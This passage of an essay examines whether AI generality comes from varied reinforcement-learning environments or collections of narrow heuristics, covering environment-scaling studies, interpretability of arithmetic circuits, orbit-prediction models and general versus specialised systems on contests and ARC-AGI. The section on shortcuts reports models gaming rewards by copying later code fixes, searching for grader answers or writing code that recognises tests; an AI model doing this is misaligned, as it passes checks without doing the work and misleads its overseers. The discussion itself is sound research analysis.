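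Sutskever also suspects that developers design environments to resemble the tests they want a new model to do well on. If so, test scores would rise faster than usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of employees on tasks from its own work. This fits his suspicion, although models could fall short for other reasons.

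Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that teaching models to use individual programs in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. One reply is that teaching a model to use a spreadsheet once is more efficient than having every copy learn separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do this, but might need to train it again for a laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

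Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, agree that reinforcement learning has generalised poorly but attribute this to a lack of variety in the training tasks. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they compare reinforcement learning to language modelling before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model for each task. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning would need tasks equal to about 10,000 years of human work to use as much computation as pretraining. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

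To get that many tasks, they propose having models copy existing software, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. They doubt this would be enough to automate all work, because a model might become an excellent programmer and still be bad at management.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument when Patel interviewed him for *We are near the end of the exponential* in February 2026. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei said Anthropic likewise builds environments to get generalisation, rather than to cover every skill. Patel asked why companies then put so much effort into teaching models to use particular programs, and Amodei replied that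 he could speak only for Anthropic.

These purchases, like developers' spending on specialised data, cannot show whether skills transfer, because they could make sense either way. Barber and Denain found growing demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports, which fits Patel's view slightly better. A more direct test is to train models in some environments and measure their performance in others.

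### Do more environments help with unseen ones?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. Mechanize's prediction depends on the third. The paper adds that language agents often fail when the rules change.

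*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the three factors separately in models of three sizes. Success on held-out tests improved with every factor, but fastest with the number of environments. The researchers kept the total number of attempts the same and spread them over more environments, so longer training doesn't explain this improvement. Adding more kinds of task made little difference until the environments varied too. A likely reason is that each environment has its own actions and responses, so a trick that works in one will often fail in another.

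Earlier experiments had similar results. *RLVE* (2025) introduced 400 environments with automatically checkable problems, and found that training on more of them consistently improved performance on environments left out of training. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), one group of models practised on 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and another on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds. The second group did better at mathematics, which neither had practised. This is close to Sutskever's comparison, in that the models with less but more varied practice did better.

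The strength of the original model matters as well. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes training models to use software tools in artificial environments. Supervised fine-tuning on successful examples raised average scores on three outside tests by 4 to 12 points. Reinforcement learning raised scores further, but smaller models gained less reliably because they tended to learn poor strategies that did not work in new environments. Since supervised fine-tuning transferred well here, the damage that Huan and colleagues saw may have come partly from training on mathematics alone.

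These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning generalises to new environments if the training is varied enough. They support Mechanize's prediction more than the idea that each environment teaches only its own skill. But the new environments were fairly similar to the old ones, usually with short tasks and clear measures of success. The experiments also don't refute Patel's point about efficiency, because a person can learn an unfamiliar program without first practising in hundreds of others.

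### When does a shortcut win?

Variety is less useful if the model can earn the reward without learning the intended skill. In one XLand task, an agent had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope, and earned nothing while holding it. An agent from the fourth round of training repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it was in the air. An agent from the fifth round threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the game. This real solution earned much more than the shortcut, so the reward favoured the real solution.

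Programming tasks do not always offer this advantage. If a model has to fix a bug in an old version of a program and can access later versions, it can copy the fix and pass every test. Learning to find bugs would take longer and earn no more reward, so the reward does not favour it. People told Barber and Denain that models do cheat in this way, and that preventing it was the most important requirement for a good environment. Builders often need many rounds of checking before a grader is reliable.

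Training on more environments removes the advantage of a shortcut that works in only a few of them. For example, a model can't copy a later version of the code if the files don't contain one. But some shortcuts are general, such as searching for the grader's answers or writing code that recognises the tests. If many environments have the same weakness, training on a variety of them will favour these shortcuts too, as it favours any method that works on many tasks.

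## Is a general model built from narrow parts?

A model that does well at many tasks may have one mechanism that handles them all, or many that each handle a few. Both kinds of model can give the same answers on familiar problems, but they should differ on new ones. For example, a model with separate circuits for counting bricks and counting apples could be perfect at both and still be unable to count bottles, while a model with a single counting circuit could count bottles straight away.

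### Is there a threshold?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. The algorithm takes in any new set of concepts and works out how to plan with them. Someone who forgot everything about noughts and crosses, then heard the rules an hour before playing an opponent who moves at random, would probably win easily. Ruthenis thinks this is mainly because people can work out good moves from the rules, such as taking the centre, without much trial and error.

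Ruthenis compares this ability to Turing completeness, which lets a computer carry out any possible computation. A system either has that property or doesn't, and one that falls just short can do far less.

Ruthenis does not expect simple training to produce the general algorithm, because that algorithm is useful only to a system that already has a detailed model of the world and many heuristics, and narrow algorithms need fewer resources to solve simple problems. On this view, training favours narrow solutions up to some level of complexity and a general one above it, so we would learn little about the general algorithm from experiments on small networks.

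In 2023 Ruthenis thought language models were still below the threshold. They could work out 3 + vulpnftj if a prompt said that "vulpnftj" equals −1, although they had almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis suggests that they have an arithmetic module with a blank for the variable's name. A higher module for solving equations has a blank for the type of equation, and the hierarchy continues up to mathematical reasoning as a whole. A model can fill these blanks in so many ways that it can respond to almost any prompt, but only gradient descent can add a new module.

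Yudkowsky had similar doubts in his 2021 debate with Ngo. He regarded GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo understood him to believe that such a system needs a sharp change in its algorithms before it can reason reliably in unfamiliar domains, such as open scientific problems.

Ngo saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that a system that memorises more and more real-world patterns has to start describing them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, so it gradually develops a model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that even if this is true, models like GPT-3 might never reach human depth, just as earlier types of network had trouble with deeper patterns. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his view had not predicted their success.

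One commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Extremely simple systems meet it, and ordinary computers met it decades ago without becoming intelligent, even when programmers gave them general planning methods. The commenter thought most progress comes from accumulating better concepts and heuristics. Another reader accepted that there might be a threshold, but expected heuristics to become steadily more general until they crossed it, with no sudden jump in ability.

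This second reply seems right to me as a point of logic, because gradual changes can produce a yes-or-no property. For example, a bath fills gradually, but at any moment the water either has or hasn't reached the overflow.

A sharp difference in what systems can do in principle therefore need not come from a sharp change in how they work. Ruthenis also expects a weak general component to be very hard to detect from a model's answers, because the model would still rely mostly on heuristics. For this reason, researchers have looked for evidence inside the models.

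### How do language models do arithmetic?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four language models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The components whose replacement changed it a lot made up a circuit, which in one of the models, Llama3-8B, accounted for 96% of performance on arithmetic.

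That model produces the answer in the second half of its 32 layers. About 200 neurons (single units) in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer, are enough to produce it. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this sort.

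Several heuristics together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose a model has to work out 226 − 68. One heuristic favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three.

To check that the model uses these heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the heuristic applied to, and fell less on other problems. They also studied saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. The heuristics developed gradually, and disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage. Unlike in grokking, they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

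"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a table of memorised answers. The distinction between heuristics and an algorithm is not sharp, because rough parts can add up to a general method. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, each cosine alone leaves several answers with similar scores, but together the cosines give the right answer for every pair of numbers. The language models' heuristics are less reliable. Some don't activate on problems that fit their pattern, and when the model answers wrongly, its heuristics tend to give the right answer less support.

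The experiment also made the usual written method hard to use. The models received each number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, not as separate digits, and had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers column by column, which is a general procedure even if it uses heuristics for each column.

### Why might a model predict orbits without learning gravity?

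Physics offers a clearer contrast between narrow and general solutions. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much else besides:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

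Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. For predictions one step ahead in new systems, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, using a small number of true values. A model that had learned something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but this one did badly. When a program searched for formulas that fitted the model's predictions, it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from a simple method that had access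 to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on the board game Othello. Over 99% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces in the wrong places, though it allowed the same legal moves as the real board. This fits Nayebi's theorem, under which an agent need not represent a distinction that none of its tasks test.

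An incomplete model of the board can still be useful for new tasks. After a little more training, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time about which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had not learned Newton's law. One reason was that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with nothing to show which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it had only partly learned their order. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead, and used simpler orbits around a sun whose mass never changed. They also added small errors to the training data so that the models would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

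What a model learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. The researchers measured how accurately they could read certain quantities from its internal activity, with 1 being perfect.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

A model that sees only two positions can predict the next one with

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

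where r is now the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, which depends on the force. This method is sensitive to errors. If both positions have small independent errors of the same typical size, the error in 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) is about 2.2 times as large. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors, and models that could see more positions did predict more accurately.

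Training favoured Kepler's narrower solution because it scored better. The researchers got Newton's solution by removing the information that Kepler's relied on. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would work better in unfamiliar situations, but that would not have lowered its training loss. Training would favour learning about gravity more strongly if the model also had to predict tides and the paths of rockets.

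Language models are trained on text about all of these, yet they also did poorly in a small test by Vafa and colleagues. Three leading models from 2025 were given a planet's path and the force at ten points, and had to predict the force at the remaining points without being told that the values were forces. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty may have been recognising that it applied.

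### Does it matter how a model gets the right answer?

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal workings affect what it can learn next, even if it already answers every question correctly. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network drew each image by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site produced variations on the networks behind them.

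The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same arrangement of neurons, to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical. But the Picbreeder network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses it throughout, whereas the copy has no clear symmetry until its output. Changing one parameter of the Picbreeder network might make the skull wink or widen its mouth, while similar changes to the copy produce meaningless distortions.

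Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation "fractured", because it handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three attempts when they asked it to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fractures could remain even when the answers are correct.

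That is possible, but the skull is weak evidence for it. The second network had to draw only one picture, so it gained nothing from a representation that would make other skulls easy to draw. Picbreeder's visitors kept breeding from the networks whose variations interested them, which indirectly selected for networks that varied in sensible ways. Training a language model is more like drawing millions of related pictures than copying one, and this variety favours shared parts. The example does show that a perfect score is not enough to tell how easily a model will learn something new, and a fractured model could be very broad without being adaptable.

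### Which parts do large models share?

Researchers have also found parts of a large model that serve many purposes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal activity represented "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, while separate parts produced the word in the right language. The proportion of internal features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model, which suggests that sharing increases with scale.

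They also found that the model planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. Given a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the next line, then wrote a line leading up to that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. This is real planning, because the choice of a later word shaped the earlier ones, but it covers only one line of verse and is much narrower than a general-purpose search that could accept any problem.

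The same study found that Claude combined heuristics to add numbers, much like the models Nikankin and colleagues examined. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the answer's approximate size and another worked out that it must end in 5. However, the part that dealt with a 6 and a 9 was also active in very different texts, such as a citation in which the model had to infer the year from a journal's volume number. The rule is narrow, covering only one pair of digits, but the model can apply it to many subjects.

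A part of a model can therefore perform a narrow computation that is useful across many tasks. In Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuits, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, and the rest also helped with at least one other.

This evidence fits Ngo's continuum better than a sharp change. Heuristics formed gradually, and the larger Claude model shared more between languages. But the evidence does not refute Ruthenis, who expected models of this period to consist of heuristics and reusable modules. Lindsey and colleagues could also have missed a more general mechanism, because they got a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

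### What does uneven performance tell us?

AI systems are often very good at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its agents completed, without help, 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models. If a single general ability were responsible for both, we might expect a smaller difference.

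In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against drawing conclusions from such gaps. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes current chatbots as "savant" systems that surpass people in some respects and fall far short in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by how many kinds of goal and environment a system can handle, but they think there is no principled way to reduce it to a single number.

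Image classifiers can mistake one object for another after changes to the picture that people cannot see. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people do not notice, which counts against critics who had taken the mistakes as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People also make mistakes that would look absurd to a different kind of mind, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

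Human abilities are uneven too. People easily learn to speak, but they have small working memories and struggle with abstract logic. Their success at the four-card puzzle depends on what the cards are about, much as GPT-3's success at addition depended on the numbers involved. If uneven performance ruled out general intelligence, people would not be generally intelligent.

Both views also predict that a model's performance will be uneven. A model made of narrow parts will do well only where it has suitable parts, while one with a general mechanism will still do better where it has more knowledge, clearer feedback or easier tasks. Any of these three differences could explain the gap that OpenAI found. Ruthenis adds that heuristics may often override a weak general component, as instincts do in people.

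Chilson and Schwitzgebel may go too far in rejecting a single scale, however. They say that such a scale loses a great deal of information if different abilities are only weakly correlated, but Epoch AI found that scores on quite different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model's score on one test therefore helps predict its scores on others.

### What would separate the two views?

Ruthenis doubts that any simple behavioural test could show whether a model has passed the threshold. A model might play a newly invented game well because the game resembles others in its training data. Founding a new science would be a more conclusive test, but most people would fail it.

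Another test would be to train a model only on what people knew up to some date, then see whether it could make the discoveries that followed. Ruthenis argued that the result would depend on how many years of discoveries the researchers left out. If they left out only a few years, a model might succeed by combining ideas from distant subjects that no single person knows. If they left out everything from 1940 to 2020, only a genius could make the missing discoveries. Ruthenis accepted that a period in between might work, but did not know how to find it. One reader suggested removing a single field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that led people to develop it.

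AI proofs of famous theorems do not settle the question either. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while still lacking much generality, and even Yudkowsky was willing to accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before anyone built the kind of AI he feared. The AI-assisted proof of November 2026 therefore fits both their views.

A series of tests at increasing distances from the training data would be more informative than one very hard problem. Researchers could invent games that have less and less in common with existing ones, explain the rules fully, and compare models with people who were given the same explanation. If a model relies on narrow parts, its results should get worse as fewer of those parts apply. If Ngo is right, more varied training should gradually increase the distance at which models still do well. If Ruthenis is right, models above the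 threshold should do well even at distances where all earlier models failed.

Researchers could then disable whatever a model used to learn one of the unfamiliar games and test it on other new problems, such as an invented system of law. If a single algorithm handles everything new, the model should get worse at all of these problems but remain fairly good at familiar tasks, for which its heuristics are enough. If it has only a large collection of parts, it should get worse mostly at similar games.

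Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would show when such an algorithm developed. Gradual development would not refute Ruthenis, who compares the change to grokking, in which a circuit builds up before performance jumps. A model that learned unfamiliar tasks as well as people do, but in which thorough searches found only a collection of narrower parts, would be much stronger evidence against the threshold view.

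## Do general systems displace specialised ones?

Gradient descent determines what a network learns, but developers decide which networks to train, and customers decide which finished systems to pay for. The most direct evidence about whether general or specialised systems do better comes from tasks that both have attempted. Clean comparisons are rare because people can specialise a system through its architecture, its training data or the software around it, and many specialised systems start out as general models.

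### Did hand-made strategies help in programming contests?

In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialised version of its general reasoning model o1 in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares that version with the company's next general model, o3.

OpenAI made the specialised version, o1-ioi, by giving o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Its engineers also designed a strategy for the contest, in which o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem. The system ran these programs on test inputs the model had written and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones, up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

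o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each, and the researchers simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning. It scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, where programmers have ratings like those of chess players.

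| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full contest strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, 407 of which came from the hand-made strategy. The next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher still without that strategy. Under the usual rating formula, a 510-point lead gives about a 95% chance of beating the lower-rated player. o3 had also learned part of what the engineers had built by hand. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but reliable and compared the two programs' outputs.

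This was not a controlled experiment, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1, so its lead doesn't show that generality itself helped. OpenAI also didn't report how o3 would have done with o1-ioi's full strategy, and later work suggests that such strategies remain useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with a similar method of grouping and ranking its programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that also retrains the models on contest problems.

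So specialising a model gives it an advantage over the general model it came from, but a better general model can soon overtake the specialised one. The engineers then have to decide whether to specialise again.

### Which systems proved the theorems?

Mathematics followed a similar course. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model trained on artificial geometry problems with a program that applied the rules of geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems,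 whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Google DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini, but gave it additional training on mathematical reasoning and general hints about Olympiad problems. Specialised systems had improved too. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean.

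General models went on to solve research problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that solved it, had also beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

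A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) credits it to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude, a general model. It is harder to classify the system behind OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI had specialised the model they ran on.

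| Result | System | General or specialised? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Olympiad, algebra and number theory | AlphaProof | Specialised |
| 2024 Olympiad, geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised |
| 2025 Olympiad | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical training |
| 2025 Olympiad | OpenAI's experimental model | General |
| Cycle double cover conjecture (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | General |
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (2026) | OpenAI's agents | Unclear |
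| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Claude, with a mathematician | General |

These results can be used to test a prediction Ngo made in 2021 in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He expected systems that were far from general to keep mastering tasks, as they had with chess and Go, until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

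AlphaProof seemed to support Ngo's view for a while, but the leading theorem-provers are now some of the broadest systems anyone has built. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve open problems. The same model can fill in tax forms, design circuit boards and search for flats. Ngo was wrong if he meant that narrow systems would master theorem-proving first.

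His wording could also mean, more weakly, that AI would prove great theorems before it had all the generality people thought this required. This weaker claim has held up better, since Epoch AI found that leading models still fell short of the standard it expects of employees. But it is also much easier to satisfy, because a system could be extremely broad and still lack some ability people had considered essential.

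### Where do specialists still win?

In chess, unlike in mathematics, general systems have not displaced specialised ones. Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any human and can run on a phone. A general model that chose moves through written reasoning would need far more computation per game. Even if one eventually played as well, a customer who only wanted good chess moves would have little reason to pay for it.

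Language models are even less suited to predicting the weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a network trained on decades of weather records. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regular forecasts with its own machine-learning model.

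GraphCast represents the state of the weather at one moment with about 235 million numbers. A language model writing 1,000 numbers a second would need about 65 hours to write out one state, and GraphCast's ten-day forecast contains 40 such states. Text is a very inefficient form for this output, however much meteorology the language model has learned.

AlphaFold has a similar advantage, because its architecture suits the geometry of molecules. It also shows that specialisation is a matter of degree. AlphaFold 2 was designed for proteins, whereas AlphaFold 3 covers proteins, DNA, RNA and many smaller molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) reported in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that this broader model beat specialised tools for predicting how drugs bind to proteins, and others for DNA and RNA. This is what we would expect if the tasks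 all depend on the physics of how molecules fit together. Training on an unrelated task, such as doing laundry, would not help the model learn that physics.

The commercial case for specialised models rests more on routine office work, such as sorting customers' emails or extracting dates from invoices. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes 310 small models, each fine-tuned for one of 31 tasks. On average, they scored 10 points higher than GPT-4, a much larger general model from 2023. Small models also cost less to run, while a general model's reasoning can be expensive. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports a cost of about $4 per task for GPT-6.2 Astra on one broad set of tests.

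Whether the saving is worth it depends on volume. Suppose that it costs F to build and maintain a specialised model, which then handles each request for s, while a general model charges g. The specialised model is cheaper when the number of requests is greater than

F / (g − s)

If F is $50,000, s is 0.1 cents and g is 2 cents (all invented figures), the threshold is about 2.6 million requests. If a new general model handles the same work for 0.2 cents, the threshold rises to 50 million. For a business with 10 million requests, building a specialised model would have saved money before the price cut but not after it.

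Specialised models are therefore most attractive for large, stable tasks. General models have the advantage on rare tasks, because few businesses would spend $50,000 to automate something they do 100 times a year. Developers can also compete on price without specialising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work, and both are general.

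### What happened on ARC-AGI?

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure adaptability. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows two or three coloured grids, each paired with a transformed copy. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has a different rule, practice on old puzzles should be of limited help.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced a very small network that did surprisingly well at this. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and only two layers, but it makes up for its size by applying those layers repeatedly. It stores the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes, updates the notes six times, and then revises the answer. It can repeat this many times before giving a final grid.

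| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The tiny network beat DeepSeek-R1, which had nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, but lost to Grok 4. The paper describing the network won first place in the paper category of the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest for open solutions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

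However, the network was specialised in almost every respect. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate copies for ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mazes. The best design for Sudoku solved 87% of very hard puzzles but none of the mazes, while the design that solved 85% of the mazes solved 75% of the Sudoku puzzles. For ARC-AGI, the network learned from 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated.

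Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the network also depends on a learned code that identifies each puzzle, which it receives along with the grid. A released copy of the network solved 40% of the puzzles with the right codes but none with a blank or random code, although the grids were the same. They suggest that each code may select a small program for one puzzle, which the rest of the network then runs. They have not confirmed this by looking inside the network, but a system that needs a code for every puzzle is not ready to handle new ones as they arrive.

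They also found that much of its accuracy came from voting. The network solved 29% of the puzzles in a single attempt, and reached 40% only by attempting 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and choosing the most common answer. The repeated revisions added little, since a single step reached 38%.

The best general models were already ahead of it in 2025, and their lead has since grown. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Small networks have also improved, but much less. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard.

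The strongest entries in that contest had to run offline on modest hardware, which might have favoured small specialised systems. Yet *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.2% on the same leaderboard with a general language model. Frieder compressed the model to fit on four small graphics processors, then had several copies write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder concluded that the score came from many choices working together, including some additional training.

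The best argument for specialised systems here is again their low cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a puzzle-solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored only 13.3% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, but cost $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 contest winner scored 24% and cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

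ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without stated rules or goals. A system gets full marks only if it completes every level in no more moves than a human baseline. General models at first scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100% on an adapted setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the previous version of Astra in the two setups, which differ in what the model can remember. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

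The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but the adapted score seems more relevant for judging what Astra can learn, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move in a game. Keeping earlier reasoning helps a model with almost any long task, so the adaptation did not turn Astra into a specialist at these games.

The memory problem also explains how GPT-5.6 Sol could solve the cycle double cover conjecture but score under 8% on games that ordinary people can finish. The low score was not good evidence that Sol was a narrow mathematician, because OpenAI tripled it by turning on two settings that preserved and condensed the model's reasoning. With those settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

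### A general model can make its own specialists

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised scores further without changing the models' parameters. Their software, Schema, has a general model write a program that simulates the game it is playing. The model compares the program's predictions with what happens, corrects any mistakes, and uses the program to plan its moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13%, and a pair of Claude models scored 99%.

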